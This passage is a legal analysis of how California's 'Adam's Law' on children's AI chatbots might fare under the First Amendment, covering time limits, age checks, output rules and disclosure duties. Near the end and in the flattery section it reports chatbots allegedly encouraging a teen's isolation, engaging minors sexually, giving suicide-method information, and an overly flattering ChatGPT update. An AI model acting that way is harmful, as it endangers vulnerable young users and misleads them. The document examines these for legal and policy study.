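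Virginia has the law most like the time limits in Adam's Law. It limits children under 16 to one hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent changes the limit. A federal court ruled against the state in *NetChoice v. Jones* in February 2026, and an appeal went to the Fourth Circuit the following month. In the passage Ritz quotes from the decision, the court used the language of strict scrutiny, asking "whether there are less restrictive alternatives" rather than whether the cap would work.

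The Virginia ruling is FIRE's best precedent on the time limits because the two rules work in almost the same way. But it doesn't bind courts in California, and the Virginia law cuts a teenager off from other people on Instagram, who lose a listener as well, whereas only Rosa and the operator lose anything when her time with the chatbot runs out. A court that doubts whether a chatbot's output is speech could find that difference important.

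| Law | What it restricts for minors | Test | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 976, private accounts | Contact with users the minor isn't connected to | Intermediate scrutiny | State won in the Ninth Circuit |
| California SB 976, likes | Seeing how many likes a post has | Strict scrutiny | State lost in the Ninth Circuit |
| California SB 976, feeds | Recommendations that use the minor's data | Neither, since the judge found no speech by the companies | State won in the trial court; appeal pending |
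| Ohio | Opening an account without a parent's consent | Strict scrutiny, according to two of three judges | State won in the Sixth Circuit |
| Virginia | More than an hour a day on a platform | Strict scrutiny | State lost in the trial court; appeal filed |

The Eleventh Circuit's ruling for Florida supports California's position because it found Florida's law probably content-neutral. That ruling was also divided, and the dissenting judge, whom Ritz quotes, wrote that the Florida law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all" online.

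A court in California will start from the Ninth Circuit's decision, so intermediate scrutiny is the likelier test for the time limits. This is still fairly uncertain, because the definition in Adam's Law is narrower than the one Nelson approved, and he found even one exemption in that law difficult.

### How an operator finds out a user's age

The limits can work only if the operator knows which users are children or treats every user as a child. Children have long got round age rules by entering a false birthday. Ohio's lawyer accepted that they could do this under the state's social media law, telling the trial court that it was "a self-reporting statute" and that companies need not check whether a child had lied. FIRE's page on the case, *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, nevertheless describes the law as requiring every user, including adults, to verify their age. Adam's Law leaves less room for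 that disagreement because it requires operators to determine users' ages unless they give every user the protections meant for children.

The process begins with the Digital Age Assurance Act, the law on age signals that Newsom signed as AB 1043. Eichen and Leong explain how it works for an app:

1. The operating system collects the user's age when someone sets up an account on the device.
2. When the user downloads and opens the chatbot app, the developer must request an age signal.
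3. The operating system or app store sends back one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
4. The law then treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age range.

Rosa's phone would send the bracket for ages 13 to 15, and the operator would apply the default limits. The developer would learn her bracket but not her birthday. The bracket could be wrong, however, because the Act doesn't require proof of the age someone enters during setup. If Rosa had set up the phone herself and claimed to be 19, the chatbot would treat her as an adult.

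The signal often won't reach a chatbot that someone opens in a web browser. In that case the operator must meet the standard from SB 976, which requires it to have "reasonably determined" that the user isn't a minor. The state's Attorney General has to define that phrase. The proposed regulations, published in May 2026, would allow a company to estimate age from a picture of the user's face, check a government identity document, or use cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. They would not accept a user's own statement of age. The regulations were still proposals in mid-September, and Eichen and Leong expected the Attorney General to finish them by the end of the year.

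A person using the app may therefore rely on an age that somebody once typed into a phone, while a person using the same chatbot in a browser may have to show their face. If California has to prove that the burden on browser users is necessary, FIRE can ask why a typed age is good enough for app users.

An operator can also skip age determination and give all users the children's protections. This option matters less in apps than in browsers, because the Digital Age Assurance Act already requires an app's developer to request the age signal. The operator will therefore usually learn which users are adults and can then change their settings. In a browser, an operator could let anonymous visitors in immediately with the children's settings.

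An operator that takes this option must apply the protections to "all users", and the only exception lets it change the default limits for someone it knows is not a child. Under a literal reading, a 40-year-old who proves her age could get longer sessions but still not a chatbot that simulates romantic interest in her. A court might avoid that result by noting that the output rules refer only to child users, and an operator could avoid it by determining users' ages in the first place.

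### The burden on adults and on anonymity

A man in his fifties might use a library computer to ask a chatbot whether he is drinking too much. He doesn't have an account, and the computer sends no age signal. If the operator excludes children, he may have to show his face or an identity document before he can ask anything. If the operator treats everyone as a child, he can ask straight away, but the conversation ends after an hour and the chatbot won't remember it next time.

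The operator, not the user, chooses whether to require proof of age, which weakens California's argument that its law doesn't force anyone to prove their age. The state can fairly say that it left companies a way to preserve anonymity, but they have a commercial reason not to use it, because they would have to give a worse product to every adult who hasn't proved their age.

The Supreme Court protected anonymous speech in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), when it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Ritz relied on that case to argue that teenagers on social media have an interest in staying anonymous. That interest is at least as strong with a chatbot, given what people confide in it. NetChoice objects more broadly that Ohio's law makes access to speech depend on people handing over "their most sensitive, personal data".

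The burden depends on the method. Someone whose phone signals that they are an adult loses very little privacy. The cryptographic methods would also reveal little if they work as the proposed regulations describe. In the first round of the SB 976 litigation, Davila found that companies could estimate ages in the background without asking users for anything, and Nelson accepted that finding. But background estimation needs data. A company may be able to guess someone's age from years of their posts. The man in the library has given it no data, so he is more likely to face a scan.

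Courts in California have been reluctant to block age checks before they become mandatory. The Ninth Circuit held that the challenge to SB 976's checks was not yet ripe. In March 2026 it also lifted an injunction against an age-estimation duty in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, because NetChoice had not met the high standard for challenging the law as a whole, according to Legal Newsline. Neither decision held that age checks are constitutional, though the Supreme Court has come closer to doing so in a case about pornography.

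### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

In 2023 Texas passed H.B. 1181, which covers commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must verify that each visitor is at least 18, using either a government identity document or records of the person's transactions, such as mortgage or employment records. They may not keep the identifying information. A site that doesn't comply faces penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if a minor gets in as a result.

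The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, sued along with several companies and a performer. They accepted that Texas could keep pornography from children, but argued that adults have a right to see it and that many would stay away if they had to identify themselves first.

The outcome of the case depended on which test the court applied. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age checks. The Fifth Circuit applied the most lenient test, rational basis, which courts use when a law burdens no constitutional right. In June 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three.

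Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, began with *Ginsberg*, the "girlie magazines" case, under which minors have no right to material that is obscene for them. He reasoned that a state that may forbid something to minors may also enforce the ban in the ordinary way, by requiring proof of age, as shops do for alcohol and tobacco and had long done for pornographic magazines. Adults have a right to this material, but they may be required to prove their age to get it. The burden on them was therefore incidental to a rule about speech that is unprotected for children, so intermediate scrutiny was the right test.

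The Texas law easily survived intermediate scrutiny. Protecting children from pornography is an important interest, and the methods Texas chose were already in common use. Parents could have installed filtering software instead, but under that standard the alternative didn't make the law unconstitutional. Thomas gave little weight to the fear that users would be too embarrassed to identify themselves, noting that some pornographic sites had required proof of age for decades.

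In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Court had applied strict scrutiny to a federal law on online material harmful to minors, even though that law protected websites that checked ages. Thomas, writing for the majority, read the earlier cases as concerning laws that in effect banned speech between adults.

Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She thought that *Ashcroft* and three other precedents already required strict scrutiny, because the Texas law singled out speech by its content and made adults give up some privacy to see it. She added that the law might well have survived that test. She objected that the majority had excused Texas from showing that it couldn't protect children equally well while burdening adults less.

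### Whether the lighter test applies to chatbots

Thomas applied intermediate scrutiny to the Texas law because its age checks restricted access to material that minors had no right to see. But Rosa has a right to read about Reconstruction and to write about a lighthouse keeper. A challenger to Adam's Law can therefore argue that *Paxton* doesn't apply to its age checks, because they mostly restrict access to speech that the First Amendment protects for children and adults alike.

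Two later opinions support this narrow reading. In August 2025, seven weeks after *Paxton*, the Supreme Court declined to block a Mississippi law that requires a parent's consent for minors' social media accounts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that order but wrote that enforcing the law "would likely violate" the First Amendment rights of NetChoice's members under the Court's precedents. He had joined the majority in *Paxton*, so he evidently didn't think it had settled the matter for social media. A year after *Paxton*, Clay applied strict scrutiny to Ohio's law and cited *Paxton* against the state's request for the rational basis test.

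California could argue for a broader reading, in which *Paxton* treats age checks as a normal part of any valid rule that depends on age. The state would first have to persuade a court that the default limits are valid. If it did, asking users to show that the limits don't apply to them would be an incidental burden, as it was in Texas. This reading is an inference from Thomas's reasoning and goes beyond what the Court decided, but it has some force, because a state allowed to cap a 15-year-old's sessions would need a way to find out who is 15.

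The broader reading of *Paxton* doesn't save the age checks if a court strikes down the limits, and it may not add much if the court upholds them. A court that finds the limits content-neutral will probably apply intermediate scrutiny to the checks anyway, because the checks apply to a chatbot's users whatever they discuss. *Paxton* would matter most if a court held that the "social needs" definition or the exemptions made the law content-based. California would then need *Paxton* to avoid strict scrutiny, but that is the situation the decision fits worst.

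*Paxton* does fit one part of Adam's Law well, the rule on obscene output, because a state may require proof of age for such material. But the Texas law covered only sites with a large share of sexual content. A general-purpose chatbot may produce no such content in a typical week, so the obscenity rule can't easily justify checking the age of everyone who uses one, even for help with a tax return.

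It is also unclear which law burdens adults more. Texas required every adult to provide an identity document or transaction records, while California begins with a signal that discloses only an age bracket. For most people with a phone, the California check is much less intrusive, but it applies to far more speech. An adult can avoid the Texas check by giving up pornography. To avoid California's, the man in the library would have to stop asking chatbots anything, including the question he was embarrassed to ask a doctor.

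## What a chatbot may not say to a child, and what it must say

Once an operator admits a child, Adam's Law also regulates the conversation through fourteen output rules and several required disclosures to children, parents or the public. FIRE can use *Brown* more easily against the output rules than against the time limits, but the rules differ enough that a court could uphold the one on obscene material and strike down the one on flattery.

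The table sorts the rules in GovBuddy's copy of the enacted text by how a court would probably treat them if it accepted that a chatbot's output is speech.

| Group | What the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual material | Engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with a child; depicting the child or anyone else in such material, including in a sexual deepfake | Mostly unprotected speech |
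| Encouraging harm | Encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or harm to others; discouraging a child from raising health or safety concerns with a suitable adult; encouraging a child to get round parental controls or hide their use | Partly unprotected, strict scrutiny for the rest |
| Selling | Asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship; advertising that breaks the law's own advertising rules | Intermediate scrutiny, or no protection if misleading |
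| Health advice | Trying to diagnose or treat a child's health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device | Probably strict scrutiny |
| Relationships | Romantic interest in the child; excessive praise; claims to be conscious, human or capable of emotion; claims of special understanding; encouraging emotional reliance; discouraging breaks or suggesting the child needs to return often | Probably strict scrutiny |

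The "reasonable measures" standard doesn't make these rules content-neutral. A state law requiring bookshops to take reasonable measures against selling horror novels to children would still be content-based.

The exception for information about abuse, neglect, bullying and "other unsafe circumstances" helps California more. A 13-year-old can ask whether what her uncle does is abuse and get an answer. It is less clear whether the exception covers advice on staying safe while drinking at a party. A nervous operator might expect a prosecutor to call that advice encouragement to drink.

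### Sexual material and encouragement of harm

California can defend the two rules on sexual material most easily. The statute takes its definition of obscene matter from section 311 of the state's Penal Code, which uses the standard for adults. Under that standard, material is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest, shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious value. Nobody has a First Amendment right to such material, so California doesn't need the stricter standard for minors from *Ginsberg*.

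Under that definition, explicit pictures with some artistic value may fall outside the new output rules. SB 243, as LegiScan's *CA SB243* reproduces it, covered "visual material of sexually explicit conduct", whether or not it was obscene. Adam's Law replaces that duty with a narrower one.

A challenger would probably focus on scenes about fictional children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that appeared to show minors but involved no real child, because producing them had not abused anyone. A chatbot's written scene about a fictional teenager is even less like a photograph of a crime. The state can answer that the First Amendment does not protect such a scene if it is obscene. But the state also has a drafting problem, because the statute defines "child sexual abuse material" while its output rules refer only to "sexual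 abuse material". A court would probably assume that the legislature meant the defined term.

The rule on encouraging suicide is also easy to defend, although it doesn't fit neatly into a category of unprotected speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), incitement is speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A chatbot that tells a child over several weeks that death would be peaceful may not be urging anything imminent, and suicide is not a crime in California. The state would do better to argue that the words are integral to a crime, since deliberately encouraging someone's suicide is a felony there.

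State courts have split on that argument. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text message to kill himself. But in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a ban on "encouraging" or "advising" suicide and kept only the ban on assisting it. The defendant was a nurse who had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to hang themselves. The Minnesota law protected adults and covered general advocacy as well as pressure on one person. California's rule concerns encouragement to a particular child, so it has a good chance of surviving even strict scrutiny.

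FIRE would have a stronger case against less central parts of the same rule, which also covers encouraging a child to cause "severe emotional harm to others". Suppose Rosa wants to leave a boyfriend who says he won't be able to cope without her. If the chatbot supports her decision, it is encouraging something that may hurt him badly. A sensible court would limit the rule to cruelty, but the operator has to decide how to train its chatbot before any court does so.

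The two rules against secrecy raise a similar difficulty. A gay teenager might ask whether to talk about his depression with parents who would throw him out, and "no" could be good advice. The chatbot could give that advice and suggest a school counsellor instead, because the statute only protects conversations with a "qualified professional or appropriate adult". In *Brown*, Scalia accepted that a state could probably help parents enforce their own decisions, which supports the rule against getting round parental controls. But that rule also covers encouraging a child to "conceal usage", even when the parents have made no decision about it.

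### Selling to a child

Courts give less protection to commercial speech, which is roughly speech that proposes a transaction, than to other speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a state may ban commercial speech that is misleading or related to illegal activity. It may restrict other commercial speech if the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

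If a character tells an 11-year-old that it will stop being her friend unless she buys it a virtual hat, the operator is asking for money and giving a manipulative reason, so California should win. The case is harder if the character says that her subscription ends tomorrow and they will lose touch unless her parents renew it, because that may be true. The state could reply that the operator can still send an ordinary renewal notice that doesn't mention the friendship.

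The advertising rule is easier to defend because it doesn't apply to recommendations the user explicitly asks for. A child who asks which bicycle to buy can still get an answer.

### Health advice and *Chiles v. Salazar*

Until recently, California could have defended the health rule as a regulation of treatment. The Ninth Circuit had upheld bans on conversion therapy, which aims to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The court reasoned partly that the therapist's words were professional conduct. The Supreme Court rejected that approach on 31 March 2026.

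In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who offers only talk therapy, challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, and the Supreme Court ruled for her by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion rejected the state's claim that it was regulating conduct and burdening speech only incidentally, according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026). *The First Amendment in Therapy*, an article on the *Syracuse Law Review*'s website, explains that Colorado let counsellors affirm a client's identity but not try to change it. The Court called that viewpoint discrimination, which means allowing one side of an issue and banning the other. It sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny but strongly hinted that the ban would fail, SCOTUSblog reports.

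Under *Chiles*, a court would first have to decide whether California's rule restricts speech or conduct. A chatbot can only produce output, so the state would struggle to argue that a chatbot's diagnosis is conduct. The state would have to argue that the output isn't speech, which Colorado couldn't argue about a human counsellor's words.

The court would then check for viewpoint discrimination, where California is in a much better position than Colorado. Its rule bars a chatbot from telling a 16-year-old that she has anorexia and also from telling her that she doesn't. It applies equally to attempts to change a teenager's gender identity and attempts to affirm it, if they amount to treatment. The rule is still content-based because it applies to speech about diagnosis and treatment, and content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny too.

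Justice Elena Kagan wrote a separate opinion, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. The Daily Signal's *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*, a conservative commentary that celebrates the result, describes her opinion as a guide for states that want to try again with a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law. California's health rule already fits that description, but only two justices signed the opinion.

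California could also compare the rule to medical licensing. Doctors need a licence to practise, and the statute exempts chatbots that federal regulators oversee as medical devices. It is uncertain how well that comparison holds after *Chiles*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent that the ruling might make speech-only treatments "effectively unregulatable" (quoted in CAFE's *Case Brief SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban Chiles v. Salazar*). The majority might well disagree, since requiring people to qualify before they treat patients doesn't require them to hold particular opinions.

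The health rule is also broad. It covers "physical, mental, or behavioral health", with no minimum level of seriousness, so suggesting that a child drink water for a headache might count as attempting treatment. The exemption is badly drafted. It applies only if the Food and Drug Administration regulates the chatbot under both the federal law on medical devices and HIPAA, a health privacy law that a different agency enforces. Read literally, the exemption covers no chatbot. California would have a better case if the rule clearly allowed general health information and some chatbots could qualify for the exemption.

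### Romance and emotional reliance

A challenger to the six rules on relationships would rely on *Brown* and argue that the state is singling out tender, flattering or clingy speech, which is common in books and films, because it thinks such speech is bad for children.

California can reply that these rules concern what a chatbot tells a child about itself and the child. The 2005 video game law, by contrast, restricted a subject. Rosa can ask for a love story, write half of it and discuss *Romeo and Juliet* for her English class, because the statute bars only romantic interest "in the child". The romance rule is therefore fairly narrow, but it becomes harder to apply if Rosa plays Juliet and the chatbot plays Romeo, because the word "simulating" suggests that pretending counts.

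The rule against encouraging emotional reliance is broader. If a child says that nobody else understands him, a chatbot might break the rule by replying "You can always talk to me" or even "I'm here if you need me", which most people would consider ordinary kindness. The state would say that the chatbot can comfort him and then suggest a friend, teacher or helpline. That is probably good advice, but under strict scrutiny California would have to prove that such replies cause harm, and the evidence of harm is weaker for comforting replies than for romantic ones.

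A rule against discouraging breaks is easier to defend. A chatbot that answers "I have to go to bed" with "Please don't leave me" is prolonging the use of a product, and California could defend the rule alongside the time limits. But the rule still restricts particular words, so the state couldn't count on intermediate scrutiny.

### How much praise is excessive?

An eight-year-old shows a chatbot a four-line poem about her dog, and it tells her she is a wonderful poet, as most adults would. A 17-year-old pastes in a dull college application essay, and the chatbot calls it one of the finest it has ever read. If he believes that and submits the essay, the praise could do him real harm. The statute bars "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", so the operator has to train one system to praise the poem this way but not the essay.

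A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits or if it invites arbitrary enforcement, and courts apply this test more strictly to laws that affect speech. The Ninth Circuit applied it in its March 2026 ruling on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. The state won on most points, but the court continued to block rules against using children's data or manipulative designs in ways "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. Robert Corn-Revere of FIRE was one of NetChoice's lawyers in the case.

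California had pointed to clear examples, such as using data to connect a child with an abuser. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court, considered these extreme and asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. He also rejected the argument that companies were safe because the rules covered only harm they knew or had reason to know about, since nobody could say what counted as harm.

A challenger could use the same reasoning against the flattery rule. "Reasonable measures" describes how hard the operator must try without defining what it must prevent. The phrase about context doesn't clarify much, because it doesn't specify whether the chatbot should sound like a teacher, a grandparent or a literary critic.

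California can answer that the design code required businesses to predict a practice's effect on any child, whereas praise is visible in the chatbot's reply and an operator can test for it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it was overly flattering, so companies can recognise bad cases. But Smith argued that bad cases don't show how to decide ordinary ones. This rule is the most likely of the output rules to fail for vagueness. The rule on romantic interest also concerns affection but is much clearer.

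### May a chatbot claim to be conscious?

Suppose Rosa asks her chatbot whether it is conscious. The chatbot may say no, or say that nobody knows, but its operator must take reasonable measures to stop it from saying yes. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, treats the question as open. A challenger could therefore argue that California has allowed one answer to a disputed question and banned the opposite one, as Colorado did in *Chiles*.

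The state's best response is that the law regulates what a product claims about itself. A toy company could expect little sympathy if its dolls told children, "I'm alive, and I'll die if you leave me alone." The chatbot can still explain why some philosophers believe machines could be conscious and help Rosa write an essay defending that view, but it can't present itself to her as proof.

This reply works very well for the ban on claiming to be human, because that claim is a falsehood about what the operator is selling and no serious person disputes the facts. It works less well for "sentient" and "conscious". A state can punish misleading claims about a product, but it must first show that they are misleading, which is hard to do while experts disagree. The ban on claiming to be "capable of emotion" is unclear, because chatbots often write "I'm happy to help" and that polite phrase may or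 may not count as a claim.

A court could uphold the ban on chatbots claiming to be human and strike down the rest. The rule would then prohibit the most dangerous deception, but a chatbot could still tell a lonely child that it suffers when she is away.

*Chiles* could also threaten other rules if courts read it broadly. The statute bars a chatbot from encouraging a child to drink but lets it discourage drinking, which a challenger could describe as favoring one viewpoint. But that argument would also make every law against soliciting theft suspect, since those laws leave people free to preach against stealing. The better distinction is between urging a particular child to do something harmful and expressing a general opinion. The chatbot may still argue, for example, that the drinking age is too high.

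### The *Zauderer* rule on factual disclosures

The First Amendment also limits compelled speech, because freedom to speak includes freedom to stay silent. But the law often requires sellers to disclose facts, such as ingredients and interest rates, and courts don't apply strict scrutiny to every such requirement.

The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for women injured by a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield. His advertisement promised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost but didn't mention that they might have to pay court costs, and Ohio disciplined him for the omission. The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. It reasoned that an advertiser has little interest in withholding facts about his terms, so a state may require him to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial"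 information if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

Two Ninth Circuit rulings show the limit. In 2019 the court let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in certain ways could expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow, a fact that nobody seriously disputed. In 2023 it ruled against California's warning that the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer, because scientists and regulators disagreed about whether it does.

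*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018) further limited *Zauderer*. California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about state-funded abortions. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services, not the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject.

### The reports the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024

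The design code also led to the compelled-speech ruling most important to Adam's Law. The code required a business to write a report before offering a new online service that children were likely to use. The report had to assess eight kinds of risk, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". The business then had to make a timed plan to reduce or remove the risks, and it had to give the report to the Attorney General on request.

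In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that this duty probably violated the First Amendment in every application. California argued that a company could assess the risk without giving an opinion on what was harmful. The court disagreed, using the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more content about them. The company can't assess that risk without deciding which material about eating disorders is harmful.

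The court objected to the forced opinion and to the required plan to reduce risks, which it said turned companies into censors for the state. It applied strict scrutiny and found less restrictive options, including voluntary content filters, education for parents and children, and existing criminal laws. The reports were confidential, but the First Amendment can apply even when only the government will read the compelled speech.

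But the court did not rule out every reporting requirement. It contrasted the design code with a California privacy rule that requires large companies to count the requests they receive about personal data, a factual matter. It also said that requiring businesses to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" might be acceptable. In a footnote, it left open whether the state could require a narrower report on design features that prolong use or on the handling of sensitive data.

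Weeks later, the same court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* on another California law, which required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, disinformation and several other categories. The court held that this requirement probably compelled companies to take positions on controversial subjects, so strict scrutiny applied and the requirement probably failed it. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce the requirement. NetChoice (2026) has since cited the ruling as a similar precedent in a complaint against Minnesota.

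### The lawsuit over AB 56's warning labels

California is now defending a more visible kind of compelled speech. AB 56, which Newsom signed in October 2025, requires social media platforms to display mental health warnings. NetChoice sued in a California federal court in October 2026, arguing that the state can't force platforms to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

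The dispute is mainly about whether the warnings are factual enough to satisfy *Zauderer*. Calvert's *The Right Not to Speak* (2026) describes them as subjective government warnings about the "supposed dangers" of social media. *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (California Attorney General, 2026) reports that Rob Bonta took the opposite view in a brief supporting Colorado's label law, and it calls the required messages "fact-based notices".

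Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court has already blocked the Colorado measure. Bonta filed his brief in the appeal. NetChoice has also challenged label laws in Minnesota and, since 13 November, New York. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Social Media Health Label Law Hit by NetChoice Suit* (2026) summarises the group's argument that a state has many ways to warn people itself.

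If NetChoice wins against AB 56, FIRE will have a new California precedent on compelled warnings about children's mental health. That precedent would help against Adam's Law only to the extent that the law requires operators to give a similar warning.

### Which duties in Adam's Law are at risk

| Duty | What the operator must communicate | Resemblance to a blocked duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice | That the child is dealing with an AI | Slight |
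| Crisis referral | How to reach a hotline or text line | Slight |
| Usage reminders | A reminder in the operator's own words | Depends on the wording |
| Child safety policy | How the chatbot is designed to prevent harm and how the operator complies | Some, to *X Corp.* |
| Risk assessment | The results of its evaluations of harm to children and the methods behind them | Strong, to the design code reports |
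| Audit summary | An outside auditor's findings on compliance | Limited |

The AI notice fits *Zauderer* almost perfectly because it is true and describes the operator's own product, unlike the notice required of pregnancy clinics. FIRE has objected that many conversations don't need one, but a disclosure can be lawful even if some customers already know the fact. FIRE could also complain about repetition, since the operator must reinforce the notice "periodically during extended interactions". A notice every two minutes would ruin Rosa's story about the lighthouse keeper, but the statute sets no interval, so the operator can choose a longer one.

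Usage reminders are safe for a similar reason. AB 56 requires a platform to display the state's warning, whereas Adam's Law leaves the wording to the operator. The operator could just tell Rosa that she has been chatting for 45 minutes. If the Attorney General later required a statement that long conversations damage children's mental health, the reminder would begin to resemble the labels NetChoice is fighting.

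The child safety policy is harder to classify. A company that describes its parental controls is stating facts about its product. But it must also describe how it designs the chatbot to prevent severe psychological harm and how it follows the output rules, including those on flattery and romance. This resembles *X Corp.* because the state has chosen the categories and the company must explain its approach to them. The categories in *X Corp.*, however, were politically charged and concerned other people's posts. Whether a chatbot should flirt with a 12-year-old is much less controversial, so the policy requirement has a better chance of surviving.

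The risk assessment is the duty most likely to fail a First Amendment challenge. Like the design code's report, it requires a company to evaluate harm to children before release and then reduce the risks. But California improved the drafting. The list of four covered harms omits the phrase "harmful content", psychological harm counts only if it is severe and foreseeable for a reasonable child, and operators don't have to send the assessment to the state.

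These changes may not be enough. The Ninth Circuit looked for "content or proxies for content", and a chatbot affects a child's mind mostly through what it writes. An operator can't assess whether its chatbot might cause severe emotional harm without deciding which replies are harmful, just as a social media company couldn't assess the risk from posts about eating disorders without making the same judgment. Keeping the document private doesn't avoid the problem, because the 2024 ruling treated forcing a company to create the report as compelled speech.

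California's better argument is that a chatbot operator is testing what its own product will produce, which is closer to a car maker's crash test. The design code, by contrast, made companies judge material that other people had written, including news and political speech, and plan how to shield children from it. But the crash test comparison works only if the chatbot's output is not the operator's speech, and that question is unresolved. If the output is the operator's speech, the state is requiring a speaker to assess and correct its own speech before publishing it, and a court would not treat that as an ordinary safety test.

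Parts of the assessment would be easier to defend in court. A company can test whether its chatbot leaks a child's address or can be tricked into making purchases without having to give an opinion on controversial speech. The 2024 footnote might also help California defend an assessment of features that prolong use. The state could have limited the duty to risks like these, but it included psychological harm, and preventing that harm was the main reason for passing the law.

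## The evidence of harm and whether the law fits it

FIRE's fifth premise is that Adam's Law would fail strict scrutiny. To rebut this, California would have to show that chatbots cause an actual problem for children and that no less restrictive measure would solve it. Whether it can do so depends on the provision, because the state has strong evidence for its rule against encouraging suicide but very little for its time limits.

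### The interest California claims

The statute does not identify the harm it is meant to prevent. The legislative findings in the enacted text on GovBuddy give reasons only for keeping audit reports confidential. A court would have to work out the state's reasons for the law from lawmakers' statements and from committee analyses of earlier drafts.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) cites the state's "compelling interest in protecting children". Few judges would dispute that interest, since the Supreme Court has long recognised a compelling interest in minors' physical and psychological well-being. But the paper does not consider whether the time limits or most of the output rules are necessary to serve it.

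Lawmakers have described two different problems: chatbots say dangerous things to children, and children spend too long with them. According to a California Senate press release, the bill aims to address "the risk of prolonged chatbot interactions by children".

The state's evidence on the second problem is thin. Staff of the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) that many studies and reports point to the addictive nature of chatbots. They quoted a magazine essay, a study of flattering chatbots and an OpenAI report on its model GPT-4o. OpenAI had noticed testers telling the model things like "This is our last day together" and called for more research into such attachments. None of these sources measured addiction in children.

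### What children use chatbots for

Most American teenagers use chatbots, mainly for information and homework. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 and their parents for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. They found that 64% of the teenagers used chatbots, about three in ten of them daily. Searching for information (57%) and getting help with schoolwork (54%) were much more common uses than casual conversation (16%) and emotional support or advice (12%).

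Common Sense Media's figures are much higher. In its survey of 1,060 teenagers in spring 2025, 72% had used an "AI companion". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that the group defined companions as "digital friends or characters" and included general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from California's school boards association, adds that the group classed 52% as regular users, including anyone who used a companion a few times a month, and that only 13% used one daily.

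Common Sense Media's later survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March. Two-thirds had used chatbots, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Of the children who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of everyone surveyed. That third is well above Pew's 12%, perhaps because the question was broader and the survey more recent.

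Whichever figure is right, millions of children confide in chatbots, and the state has good reason to care what the chatbots say back. But using chatbots for homework is far more common, and the law's time limits apply to both uses.

### Evidence about children

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists eight incidents in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence. They include the deaths of Adam Raine and Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. Peralta's family alleges that the chatbots encouraged her isolation and engaged her in sexual conversations. A 17-year-old in Georgia died after confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, which allegedly gave practical information about methods.

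Three of the eight incidents involved people aged 18 or over, whom Adam's Law isn't designed to protect. The evidence for the other five consists mostly of allegations in lawsuits. Still, a court can use the chat logs to establish what a chatbot wrote, even if nobody can prove that the child would otherwise have lived. That may be enough to support the rule against encouraging suicide, because California doesn't need a statistical study to show that urging a child to die is dangerous.

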